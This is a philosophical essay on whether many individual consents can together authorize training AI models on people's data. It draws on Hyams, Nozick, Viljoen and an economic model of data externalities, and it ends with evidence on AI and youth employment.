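# Can individual consent add up to legitimate authorization of AI training?

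## What consent can do and what AI training does

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude learn from text, images and recordings made by a very large number of people. Some of these people agreed to that use, some objected, and most were never asked. When developers do ask, they ask each person separately, through a licence, an account setting or a tick box. But they build one model from all the material and release it to everybody, including the people who objected and those who were never asked. Whether the separate permissions can make this legitimate is partly a legal question, but it rests on an older question in moral and political philosophy about how far one person's consent can extend.

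Many people think AI developers should ask for consent. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI. 90% of the public and 64% of the practitioners opposed training on copyrighted material without the holder's explicit consent, while 4% of the public and 31% of the practitioners favoured it. The respondents were recruited through university mailing lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and most live in Europe, so the exact figures can't be generalized to a whole population. But the public's margin is wide enough that a better sample would probably not reverse it. What consent would accomplish is a separate question that depends on what consent is.

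### What one person's consent changes

Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, treats consent as an act by which people change their own rights and the corresponding duties. A person can consent by saying yes to a doctor, or by staying silent when the chair of a meeting asks for objections, provided they know that silence will count as agreement.

If Ana consents to a company using her private letters, she waives her right that it leave them alone, and the company no longer has a matching duty to her. Consent can also create duties. A photographer who signs an exclusive licence gives up her liberty to sell the same pictures elsewhere, and the buyer gains a right that she not do so. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, apply both roles to AI, where consent can open up something protected, such as a voice recording, and can also bind both sides to obligations. Disputes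 about training data mostly concern the waiver, which philosophers call permissive consent. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, defines it as consent that "releases people from duties". In individual consent to training, one person waives a right of their own and so permits a developer to do what would otherwise wrong them.

Now suppose the letters are a correspondence between Ana and Ben, and only Ana consents. Her consent ends the company's duty to her, but its duty to Ben rests on his own right, which she cannot waive. Hyams does not say this explicitly, but it follows from his definition, on which consent works by changing the consenter's own rights.

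Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, argues that consent gives a "directed permission", which settles matters only between the person who gives it and the person who receives it. Suppose X gives Y permission to eat X's salad, but Y has promised Z not to eat it. If Y eats the salad, Y wrongs Z but not X. Whether Y may eat it, all things considered, also depends on what Y owes to other people, and may depend on duties Y owes to nobody in particular. Healey gives the example of a great painting whose owner agrees to its destruction. Burning it would then violate nobody's rights, but it might still be wrong.

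Some people can consent for others. Parents do it for small children, and Healey's definition covers duties to a consenter's "ward", though he leaves open what justifies the power. For adults who have lost the capacity to decide, *Consent for others* traces the usual justification to "precedent autonomy", a person's right to decide now about a time when they will no longer be able to. So the power to waive someone else's rights needs its own source, in a parent's standing towards a child or in the earlier authority of the person who can no longer choose, and does not come from the number of other people who have consented.

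On this account, each additional consent adds only one more person's waiver. Anyone who thinks that many consents together do more than this needs a further principle to justify that claim.

### Permission, authority and legitimacy

The question is hard partly because "consent" covers more than permission, and people arguing about AI can switch from one sense to another without anyone noticing.

Permitting someone to use your data is different from giving them authority to decide for you. A permission covers an act that is at least roughly specified when you consent. Healey distinguishes permissive consent from consent to authority because someone who consents to an authority becomes liable to duties that the authority has yet to impose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* adds that such duties are usually "content independent", meaning that people have to comply because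 of who gave the instruction, whatever they think of its merits. A batter who is sure that the pitch was wide still has to accept the umpire's call of a strike. Similarly, a writer who lets a union negotiate with AI developers on her behalf has agreed to terms that do not exist yet and that she may dislike.

Legitimacy is the standing to settle a matter for people who disagree with the result. The test case is the loser of an election, who has to live under a programme they never agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes legitimacy as a virtue of institutions and of the decisions people make within them. It follows the philosopher John Rawls in distinguishing legitimacy from justice, since on his view an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. Someone could therefore think a decision about AI training was mistaken but accept that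 the right body made it, or be delighted with a model but deny that its developer had the standing to decide the matter for everyone.

Political philosophers have long tried to derive legitimate rule from individual consent. In John Locke's account, people start out with authority over themselves and transfer it to a state by a social contract, and nobody comes under another's political power "without his own consent". In Thomas Hobbes's account, they all authorize a sovereign who will protect them. Both accounts rely on everyone consenting, which doesn't happen when a company asks its users about AI. Other theories don't require universal consent. One discussed in the encyclopedia's entry on authority bases legitimacy on a democratic assembly that treats each citizen as an equal in making law, and a company could appeal to a similar theory. But a user who ticks "allow training" is giving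 permission. If a company treats many such permissions as a mandate to decide for all its users, it is claiming legitimacy and owes those users an argument for why the permissions establish it.

### From collected data to a released model

How important these distinctions are depends on what developers do with the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six overlapping stages. The activities that matter most here are collecting data, pretraining, value training and release.

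Developers first gather raw material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. European Union law requires them to publish a summary of this material. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the sources a summary must cover: public datasets, private datasets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data generated by other AI models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports all of these. The data include more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. The crawled material goes back to about March 2013, more than nine years before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists physical texts that the company acquired.

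The contributors, meaning the people whose data is used in training, have different relationships with the developer. Some are customers. OpenAI may train on conversations with ChatGPT, subject to the user's settings and opt-outs. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that the company uses chats if the user allows it or sends feedback, and may also use conversations flagged for safety review. Other contributors have no dealings with the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that much of the internet relates to people, so its training data may incidentally include personal data, and this can include data about people who wrote none of the text. Both companies say that their crawlers follow robots.txt, a file in which a website can ask crawlers to stay away. The site's operator writes this file, so people who post on a forum cannot set their own.

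Contributors feel the effects of collection directly, because the developer copies their work and their private details. They may have trouble finding out that it happened. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades the European summaries, found 80 of them and lists 46 models for which it found none, though in its judgment the law requires one. It gave the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. That summary describes the most relevant crawled sites by type (research repositories, government resources, document-sharing services) without naming them, so an author cannot use it to check for a particular site.

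In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The judgement involved is the developer's, mainly about which examples to include and which to leave out. Hardly anyone outside the company is affected yet. But the contributions are no longer separate, because the examples all adjust the same weights. No one can point to a part of the finished model that came only from Ana's letters. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that if a contributor withdraws consent after training, a trace of their contribution stays in the model, and the developer can remove it only with great difficulty.

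A pretrained model can continue a text but is not much of an assistant until it goes through value training. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Developers may also write principles down. Anthropic uses what it calls a constitution, which draws in part on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and includes an instruction to pick the response "most respectful of everyone's privacy". Far fewer people contribute to this stage than to pretraining: the raters, the people who write the principles and, for some tasks, specialists paid by the developer to produce examples. Their judgement affects everyone who later uses the model, because it shapes what the model will refuse and how it handles disputed subjects. A small group chose the rule about "everyone's privacy", for example, on behalf of people it never met.

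After release, the effects spread to the population at large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people use such systems in their daily lives. Others are affected without using them. Loakman and Lin point out that developers scrape the work of authors and artists and then, in part, compete with them in the same fields. The evidence on jobs is early. The safety report finds no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. A junior copywriter who loses work this way suffers the same loss whether they contributed to the training data, refused to, or never published anything.

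### The platform with 1,000 users

In a hypothetical case, a platform has 1,000 users who post stories and photographs, and the company behind it wants to train a model on their posts. It writes to each user and clearly asks for permission. 700 agree, 200 refuse and 100 cannot be reached because they have changed address, abandoned their accounts or died. Real platforms would be unlikely to do this well. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes an imagined case in which platforms want to share users' images with a start-up for AI training and find it nearly impossible to work out whom to ask.

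Suppose that the 700 consents are valid, meaning that the users were competent, informed and free to say no. The 200 refused. The other 100 are harder to classify. On Hyams's account, silence can be consent, but only if the person knows that it will count as consent. These people do not know that there is a question, so on that account they have not consented, but they have not refused either. Under an opt-out, where the company uses data unless the person objects, their stories would go into the training set along with those of the 700.

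The model will affect people outside the platform who contributed nothing to it. One is an illustrator who has never visited the site but whose clients start using the model. Another is a man whose sister, one of the 700, wrote a story about his illness. Her consent exposes him too, which economists call a data externality.

The company could train on everything, against the express wishes of 200 people, or only on the 700 users' posts. The second option would respect the other 300 as far as their own data goes, but they would still have to live with the model, as would the illustrator and the brother. The question is therefore what, if anything, the 700 permissions authorize towards the other 300 and the outsiders, in both the use of data and the effects of the model. Authorizing an act here means making it permissible towards everyone who has a claim in the matter, whether or not they agreed.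 The answer depends largely on who has a claim. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery is worse off, but few people would say the new bakery needed the baker's consent. If the illustrator is in the baker's position, the company needs no authorization from her. The brother, whose illness is now in the training data, seems to be a different case. Training also involves a series of decisions, and a person might have a claim over some but not others.

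On one view, a developer who has valid consent from every contributor has all the authorization it needs. On another, individual consent cannot add up to authorization, because the model affects people whose rights no contributor can waive. Some treat the platform as a group that consents once enough of its members do, which requires an aggregation rule to turn 1,000 answers into one. Others would let a trustee, or an assembly of randomly chosen people, answer for those who cannot be asked individually. Other proposals would give the public a say in the values that developers train into a model, to make up for what permission to use data leaves out. Some also hold that law can authorize training without anyone's consent, as it authorizes many other things that affect people who would have refused.

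## The view that valid permissions add up

The company with 1,000 users might say that it doesn't need a mandate from the group. It only has to avoid wronging anyone, and it can do that one person at a time. A man who owes money to thirty people is free of debt once each of them has forgiven their part. None of the thirty could forgive on another's behalf, and they didn't have to hold a vote. Call this the additive view of consent to AI training. The argument for it has four premises:

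1. Training a model wrongs someone only if it infringes a claim that belongs to some individual.
2. If the holder of a claim gives valid consent to an act, the act no longer infringes that claim.
3. The developer has asked everyone whose claims the training could infringe.
4. Everyone it asked either gave valid consent or had their material left out.

It follows that the training wrongs nobody, so it is permissible towards everyone with a claim in the matter.

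The argument doesn't depend on an aggregation rule. The 700 users who agreed do not outvote the 200 who refused. Even a single refuser among a million keeps full control over their own posts but can't stop other people from sharing theirs.

### Nozick and the willing

The second premise is an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*: no wrong is done to the willing. *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (Dworkin 2011) examines the version that the philosopher Joel Feinberg used to set limits on the criminal law: a person "cannot be wrongfully harmed by conduct to which he has fully consented". On this version, someone who consents can still be harmed, but not wronged. A boxer whose opponent breaks his nose is one example. Another is an illustrator who freely licenses her drawings for training and then loses commissions to the model.

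Robert Nozick gave the additive view its fullest philosophical support in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a minimal state on the basis of individual rights. He pictures a boundary around each person that others may not cross, and writes that "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings". Locke thought you cannot permit others to do to you what you have no right to do to yourself. Nozick drops that restriction and holds that people may permit anything to be done to them, unless they have taken on an obligation to a third party not to.

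His theory of property extends this to large numbers of people. You are entitled to what you acquired justly or received by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it, and any distribution that comes about wholly in this way is just. In his best-known example, a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. By this theory, the result is just even though nobody voted for it, because each spectator was entitled to the quarter and chose to part with it, and everyone who stayed at home still has what they had before. The additive view of training data applies the same reasoning to photographs.

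One reason the developer must ask first, instead of taking the data and paying for any damage, is that it would otherwise keep the whole gain from the exchange. Suppose it would pay up to $500 for a photographer's archive, and she would accept $50. If it may take the archive and compensate her afterwards, it owes her only the $50 that leaves her as well off as before, and it keeps the $450 gain. Nozick considers this split unfair and arbitrary, and he thinks the best way to find the right price is to let the two of them negotiate.

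Nozick allows paying people afterwards when identifying them or reaching them in advance is impossible or very expensive, but he denies that a marginal gain in efficiency is enough to justify it. This might cover the 100 users whom the company cannot find, but not the 200 who refused, because he excludes cases where the obstacle is that the person says no. Even for the 100, it is doubtful that paying afterwards is enough. Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, objects to his use of compensation in defending the state, arguing that it cannot remedy the infringement of non-consenters' procedural rights. Users who complain that nobody asked them have a similar objection to being paid afterwards.

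### Asking, paying and leaving people out

So the company should train on the posts of the 700 and leave out the other 300. It doesn't strictly have to pay them, since people can waive a claim for nothing, but Nozick's point about sharing the gains is a reason to offer.

A law review note, *Training AI on User-Generated Content* (2026), proposes something close to this for social media. American states would use consumer protection law to require companies to get users' opt-in consent before training on their posts. The note expresses scepticism about paying users individually, because a few companies would owe money to an enormous number of people and nobody knows how to value one post. This is a difficulty for the additive view but doesn't refute it, because a developer that can't work out what to pay can still ask for the data free of charge or do without it.

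Leaving out people who refuse also requires noticing their refusals. *Don't train your model on my novel* describes copyright-page statements in novels that forbid AI training. These statements now appear in a sizeable minority of recent books, both self-published and traditionally published. They probably lack legal force, but the additive view concerns moral claims, and a printed refusal is about as clear as a refusal can be. Novelists who printed no such statement have not necessarily agreed to training.

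### Whether there is a claim to waive

The argument so far assumes that contributors hold claims against training. If they hold none, the developer does not need their permission. Perault (2026) comes close to this position in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In his view, anyone who can access information legally may read it, analyse it and build on it.

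Critics call training without permission theft. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, replies that it is theft only if it violates creators' property rights, and gives two common reasons to doubt that it does. The first is that models encode statistical patterns and do not store copies of the works. The second is that human artists routinely learn from one another and imitate one another's styles, so a right strong enough to prevent AI training might also prevent art students from learning from other artists' work.

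The philosopher James McIntyre, whose arguments Bozenhard reports, tries to separate the two cases. He first considers a right as strong as a patent. A human learner's freedom of thought would outweigh such a right, but a model has no such freedom, so the right would still apply to it. McIntyre doubts that authors have so strong a right, though, and prefers a comparison with art galleries, which may ban photography on their premises. Website owners may similarly ban crawlers, and creators can bargain with the owners for protection. Because this right belongs to the site, it would not by itself require the company to ask any of its 1,000 users before admitting a developer. Bozenhard objects that most artists have little leverage over the platforms they depend on for exposure.

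Bozenhard's own proposal rests on "inspirational responsibility". We can praise James Joyce for what he did with the *Odyssey*, blame a plagiarist, and ask either for reasons, but we can't do this with a model. Bozenhard therefore thinks a restriction on training need not extend to human learning. That is a reason to treat the two differently, but it doesn't show that a novelist holds a claim, and he leaves open what property right might follow. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right over training for copyright holders, which suggests that not everyone agrees they already have one.

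"Theft" is probably the wrong word for most training, since authors keep their work. But authors can have a claim without having lost anything. Hyams imagines a thief who takes an idle fishing boat and fills it with fish. Although the owner wasn't using the boat, the thief should give up the catch as well as the boat. The point about patterns doesn't resolve every complaint either. Developers copy works to assemble a dataset, and Ana can object to a company reading her private letters regardless of what the model retains. This uncertainty isn't a problem for the additive view, because a developer that asks permission is covered either way.

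### What makes consent valid

Hyams distinguishes procedural limits, which concern the conditions under which someone consents, from substantive limits, which concern what they consent to. The procedural limits cover alternatives, information and competence.

He argues that consent is invalid when a person has no reasonable option but to agree because someone has violated her rights or threatened to. If someone pushes you into a deep hole and then charges you a million pounds for a rope, they have no right to the money. An artist who would lose most of her clients by leaving Instagram may feel just as trapped by its terms. But if the platform doesn't owe her hosting, making her accept the terms or leave doesn't threaten her rights, so on this account her consent can be valid. Some philosophers disagree, and think a lack of acceptable alternatives is enough to invalidate consent even when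 nobody is to blame. The hole example is closer to the case of a developer that has already scraped a novelist's books and now offers her a small fee, knowing that she can't afford to sue. If the scraping violated her rights, her signature does little to authorize the developer's use of her books.

For their consent to be valid, people must know what they are consenting to, not just that they are consenting, unless their ignorance is negligent. A user who skips clear terms may be negligent, but one who reads vague terms and still can't tell whether they cover AI is not. People disagree about how much more the developer must disclose. Hyams describes a company that sells farmers maize seeds without telling them that the seeds will ruin the soil within five years. Some people think buyers have a right to such information, some think they have only a right not to be misled, and some recognize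 neither right. Hyams doesn't choose between these positions. Suppose a developer hides its plan to sell the model to an illustrator's own clients. Her consent is invalid if she had a right to that information, but valid if she had neither right.

Valid consent requires more competence when the stakes are higher. A small girl can buy a chocolate mouse but can't consent to surgery on her own. A fourteen-year-old who is competent to post a selfie may not be competent to license her face permanently.

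Substantive limits on consent are more controversial. Many people doubt that anyone can validly consent to torture, while Nozick would accept such consent. Ordinary training is far less extreme than torture, but an unlimited, irrevocable licence to imitate a person might be something no one can validly consent to.

### Scope, time and the autonomy trap

Pistilli and Trevelin think better-written terms would not solve the problem. They identify three difficulties, the first of which is scope. A voice actor might agree to recordings for audiobook narration, but a model trained on them could imitate him delivering hate speech, endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. Nobody can list every output in advance, so they conclude that informed consent is impossible. Companies can also infer things that people never disclosed. The American retailer Target predicted customers' pregnancies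 from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products, and its advertisements alerted one teenager's father before she had told him.

The temporality problem is that people consent at one moment, but the consequences continue. Data is hard to withdraw, developers keep modifying their models, and one model's outputs can become training data for the next. Permission given for the first model therefore has less and less to do with what later models do.

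Pistilli and Trevelin call the third problem the autonomy trap. People who consent exercise their autonomy, but they also help build systems that may later restrict it. Someone who shares their financial history may contribute to a lending algorithm that denies them credit.

The autonomy trap is the weakest of the three as an objection to validity. People validly limit their future options when they marry, enlist or sign an exclusive contract. A problem arises when they couldn't have known which options they were giving up, but that is the scope problem.

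### Broad consent, renewed consent and consent to risk

Medical researchers have faced the scope problem for decades. A biobank stores blood, tissue and health records for studies that nobody has designed yet, so it can't describe them to donors. Many biobanks instead ask for broad consent, in which donors agree to a kind of use, such as health research, under conditions that usually include ethical review and a right to withdraw. A developer could similarly ask the voice actor to permit narration, while promising to block political endorsements. Broad consent works less well for a general-purpose model, because "training AI models" rules out very little compared with "health research". Biobank donors are also reassured partly by a committee that turns down bad studies, and contributors to a training set usually have nothing like it.

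To account for changes over time, Pistilli and Trevelin suggest asking people to renew their consent when a system gains new abilities or their data makes new applications possible. That seems feasible for a few hundred voice actors under contract but is much harder for scraped text, because companies that deploy a model often lack access to the original dataset and don't know whom to ask.

The best reply to the scope problem is that people can consent to a risk without knowing how it will turn out. A climber doesn't know which hold will break. Nozick notes that workers in dangerous jobs receive higher wages whether or not they are ever hurt. If consent required a list of every outcome, hardly anyone could consent to surgery. Lawyers have reason to be careful with this reply, however. *Rethinking Risk-Taking* calls for the abolition of the volenti defence in English negligence law, partly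 because it rests on unjustified ideas about people agreeing to risks. Someone can know about a danger without giving up any complaint about it, as pedestrians do when they cross a busy road. So the developer needs an express agreement that names the kinds of risk involved. An actor who agreed to the risk that the model might imitate his voice in advertisements hasn't accepted the risk that it might do so in hate speech, if nobody mentioned that.

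Some contributors can give valid consent to training if its purposes are narrow, the disclosure is honest, and they have a real option to refuse. Voice actors under a specific contract plausibly meet these conditions, but users who clicked through a vague update to a platform's terms probably do not.

### The people nobody asked

Improving consent forms does not support the premise that the developer has asked everyone whose claims the training could infringe. Unlike Chamberlain's spectators, who gave away their own quarters, the woman who posted a story about her brother's illness gave away something that was partly his.

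Defenders of the additive view can reply that many people affected by a model have no claim against it. Nozick would say this of the illustrator who loses clients, because he thinks that competing with a seller does not wrong her. But he accepts that permissible transfers can combine to wrong someone who took no part in them. On his theory, nobody may buy up all the drinkable water in the world, even if every seller agrees, because the purchases together would leave everyone else worse off than if the water had stayed free to use. He expected free markets almost never to produce such a case, and training rarely resembles one, since it leaves the original texts and pictures in place. Nozick also admits that natural-rights theories have no principled way to say how small a risk must be before you may impose it on someone without asking.

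The 200 people who refused are in a similar position. If they have a claim about what the model does after release, the company has not met it by deleting their files.

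## The view that training affects people who were never asked

Even if the company deletes the posts of the 200 users who refused, it can still learn about them from people who resemble them. Suppose many of the 700 who agreed have written about being depressed, and the model learns how depressed people tend to write. The company could then run the model on a single public comment by one of the 200 and get a fair guess about whether she is depressed, although it trained only on posts from people who gave permission.

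Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, use the term "tyranny of the minority" for "a choice forced upon the majority by a consenting minority". Target's pregnancy predictions are an example. The retailer's analysts looked for distinctive buying habits among the tiny share of customers who had disclosed a pregnancy through its baby shower registry. They then searched everyone else's records for the same habits to guess who else was pregnant.

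The argument assumes that people who consent resemble people who don't. Barocas and Nissenbaum write that refusing loses its value as the consenting group approaches a representative sample. On some subjects the group may never be representative, since people who won't share their health records may differ in health from those who will. But a company only needs guesses that are good enough to act on, and Target evidently thought its guesses met that standard.

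### Predictions about people outside the data

Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, argues that such guesses invade privacy in a new way. A predictive model can produce sensitive information about someone who appears nowhere in the training data. Hacking into protected records and re-identifying people in anonymous ones both work only if the victim's own record is there to find. In the 1990s, for example, the student Latanya Sweeney used a voter register to find the governor of Massachusetts in a set of supposedly anonymous medical records.

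On Mühlhoff's definition, a prediction violates someone's predictive privacy if it concerns personal information, the person doesn't know about it or doesn't want it, and it could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction doesn't have to be correct, since an employer who wrongly concludes that an applicant abuses drugs will still turn him down. Mühlhoff includes the last condition to avoid an idle debate about whether the private guesses most people make about one another every day are violations too.

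If people have a claim to predictive privacy, the additive view is hard to defend, because the developer would need consent from everyone the model might be applied to.

Mühlhoff compares sharing data to driving a car, where each driver adds a little to the pollution that everyone breathes. But he points out that, unlike exhaust fumes, which only do harm, shared data can improve medical diagnosis for people who contributed nothing. He adds that halving the number of drivers makes the air much cleaner, whereas half the users may still supply enough data to train the model.

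### Vertical and horizontal relations

The legal scholar Viljoen (2021) gives the fullest theory of these effects in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, which describes two kinds of relation that data creates. A vertical relation connects a person to the company that collects their data, and terms of service and privacy law mostly deal with this kind. A horizontal relation connects that person to everyone who shares a feature with them that the company can use, such as a neighbourhood, a shopping habit or a tattoo.

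In her main example, a company trains software to recognise gang tattoos, and the police use it to pick out suspects. Suppose the training pictures include one the police took of a man called Adam while he was in custody. If Adam had a right to refuse, he would probably use it, which would protect both him and a stranger with the same tattoo. Now suppose instead that Adam has left the gang and regrets joining it. He posts his tattoo on a website for enthusiasts and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the website, trains on its pictures, and the police detain the stranger. Adam got what he wanted, so giving him more control over his data, or paying him for it, would do nothing for the stranger.

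Viljoen agrees that the stranger's detention is a data externality, but she thinks the term leaves out a difference between data companies and polluters. A polluter would get rid of its smoke if it could, whereas a data company wouldn't give up its ability to draw conclusions about strangers, because much of its income depends on it.

Viljoen makes the connection with consent explicit in a shorter essay, *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*. "I cannot consent on behalf of another", Viljoen writes, though in practice sharing one's own data has that effect all the time. Someone who sends a sample to a genetic testing company, for example, also reveals information about their biological family. Ari Waldman, who reviewed a draft of the theory for Jotwell, concludes that ordinary users become "unwitting accomplices" in the manipulation of other people. That seems harsh on someone who only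 uploaded a picture of a dog, since the company and the police decide what to do with the data. A stranger affected by its use therefore has a complaint mainly against them.

### Waterorg and Watercorp

Viljoen also argues that no set of individual rights over data could represent everyone's interests in it. She imagines a town in a dry region where an organisation records every household's water use, down to each boiled kettle. Watercorp, a private company, might use the records to raise prices at peak times, sell insights to insurers or steer people towards a client's bottled drinks. Waterorg, the public water authority, would use them to plan for droughts, when the poorest and driest districts are most likely to run out of water.

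A resident called Cate objects to Waterorg's plan because she expects it to restrict her water use. A right to withhold her records wouldn't help her much, because Waterorg can estimate her consumption from households of the same size in the same neighbourhood, and the restrictions will apply to her anyway. But if many people withhold their records, the plan gets worse for everyone, and worst for the districts that most need it. Cate and her poorer neighbours both have a real interest in what Waterorg does with the whole town's data, but they want opposite outcomes.

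So in Viljoen's view, individual consent doesn't determine whether either organisation acts legitimately. Even if Watercorp got valid consent from every household and paid for it, the residents would have no say in what it does to them as a population. Waterorg could collect the data compulsorily and still be legitimate if its institutions gave everyone's interests proper recognition. Viljoen proposes that societies treat such data as a "democratic medium", governed by collective decisions with constitutional limits.

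The example makes Viljoen's case look easier than it is, because Waterorg has both the better purpose and the more accountable structure. Suppose Watercorp planned fairly for droughts, while the town voted to have Waterorg cut off a disliked minority's water first. That vote would be wrong by Viljoen's egalitarian standard, and she says democratic governance must give special concern to some minority interests. But then voting isn't enough to make data use legitimate, and somebody has to decide which votes go too far.

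Her claim about individual rights is also too broad. It holds for rights that belong to the people who supply data, but rights could also belong to the people on whom others use it. A law that forbade the police to detain anyone because of a tattoo would protect the stranger whatever Adam agreed to. Mühlhoff's predictive privacy, as defined above, is a right of this kind. Cate's case is harder because she and her neighbours want incompatible things from the same plan, so any right of hers that settled the matter would also settle it for them.

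### A market with two users

Viljoen's examples don't show how large such effects are, or why people agree to deals that leave them worse off. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents an economic model that can be used to answer both questions.

In the model, each user has a type, a number the platform wants to predict, such as how much they would pay for a flight. Each user's data equals their type plus random noise. Without any data, the platform can only guess the average type. Its error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between its guesses and users' actual types. Leaked information about a user is the amount by which data reduces that error, whether the data comes from that user or from someone else.

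A user who sells their data is paid for it but loses *v* times the information leaked about them, where *v* is how much they value their privacy. A user who doesn't sell is paid nothing and still loses *v* times whatever leaks about them through other people's data. Each unit of leaked information is worth 1 to the platform, so it gains the total leaked information minus what it pays users.

Take two users, Rosa and Tom. Rosa values her privacy at 0.5, less than the platform values her information, and Tom values his at 2. Their types and the noise in their data each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between their types is 0.9, so they are very much alike. The leaks are then as follows:

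- Rosa's data alone leaks 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 about Rosa.
- It also leaks 0.9²/(1 + 1) = 0.405 about Tom, who has shared nothing.
- If Tom sells as well, his data adds (1 − 0.405)²/(2 − 0.405), or about 0.222, to the leak about him, for a total of about 0.627. By symmetry, the total for Rosa is the same.

The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it pays each user just enough to cover the extra leak their own data causes. If both sell, that is 0.5 × 0.222 ≈ 0.11 for Rosa and 2 × 0.222 ≈ 0.44 for Tom. Nobody pays either of them for the 0.405 that leaks through the other's data.

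| Who sells | Rosa's gain | Tom's gain | Platform's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rosa only, for 0.25 | 0 | −0.81 | 0.655 | −0.155 |
| Both, for 0.11 and 0.44 | −0.20 | −0.81 | 0.70 | −0.31 |

The platform does best by buying from both. Rosa and Tom agree to sell, and neither would gain by backing out alone, but both end up worse off than if neither had sold. The platform gains less than they lose. If their types were unrelated, Rosa would sell for 0.25 and break even. Tom would want 1 for data worth only 0.5 to the platform, so he would keep it.

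At prices of 0.11 and 0.44, however, neither friend selling is also a stable outcome. If Tom refuses, Rosa would receive 0.11 for a loss of 0.25, so she refuses too, and Tom reasons the same way. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform sets the prices and, where several outcomes are stable, gets the one it prefers. This favors the platform, since two friends who talked it over might both refuse. But Tom's loss doesn't depend on this assumption. The platform could offer Rosa slightly more than 0.25, which she would accept whatever Tom did, and Tom would still lose 0.81 without having sold anything.

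A correlation of 0.9 is extreme. At 0.5, the platform would buy only from Rosa. She would break even, the platform would gain 0.375 and Tom would lose 0.25. The total is now positive, so an economist who adds up gains and losses would approve of the sale, but Tom is still worse off because of a deal he had no part in. The model can't be used to determine whether that wrongs him, because it takes his dislike of the leak as given and doesn't address whether he has a right that the platform not learn these things.

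More generally, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the outcome is efficient if people who value their privacy more than the platform values their data have data uncorrelated with everyone else's. If any of them resembles someone who doesn't mind selling, the outcome is inefficient once they value privacy highly enough. Competition between platforms doesn't fix this and can make it worse. Agreeing to a low price also doesn't necessarily mean that someone cares little about privacy, though economists sometimes infer this from users' willingness to give data away. Tom cares a great deal and sells for 0.44 because Rosa's data has already exposed most of what he wanted to hide.

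As a remedy, they propose mediated sharing. Users give their data to a trusted mediator, perhaps a data trust, which removes whatever would reveal something about the people who don't want to sell and passes on the rest. This would protect Tom, but he would have to trust the mediator with his data, because it needs that data to know what to remove. The platform also loses a lot of information when people are very alike. With a correlation of 0.9, data that reveals nothing about Tom can reveal at most 0.19 about Rosa, compared with 0.5 from her raw data. It is also hard to see how a mediator would do this with stories like that of the woman who wrote about her brother's illness, since she put her experience and his into the same sentences.

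### Effects on work and culture

Rosa and Tom's problem is about inference, or what a platform can find out about a person. Much of the worry about generative models, which produce text and images, is different. An illustrator can lose clients to an image generator that has no information about her. The model of data markets doesn't cover her loss, because no information about her has leaked.

A similar trap may exist, though. Suppose an image model will cost each of a thousand illustrators $5,000 a year whether or not her own drawings are in it. A developer offers each of them $50 for a licence. One illustrator's refusal wouldn't prevent her loss, so each has a reason to sign, and all of them could sign a deal they would have rejected if they had voted as a group. Their signatures would show that they preferred $50 to nothing, but would be very little evidence of whether they wanted the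 model.

How much work people are losing is still unclear. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people, with no matching rise in departures. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

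In a summary of the August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these patterns are descriptive and don't establish that AI caused them. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their data than in national surveys.

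Canadian evidence points less clearly to AI. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. A later study by the same agency, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little link between AI and the fall in hiring of young people. The Bank of Canada found that unemployment risk had risen in highly exposed occupations, mainly because people had more trouble finding work, but it dates the start of the rise to 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

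AI may be closing off first jobs in some occupations, at least in the United States, but nobody has shown how much of the gap AI accounts for. If it is, consent would be an awkward remedy. An employer who doesn't create a junior post harms someone, but usually nobody can say who, and a developer couldn't have asked that person beforehand.

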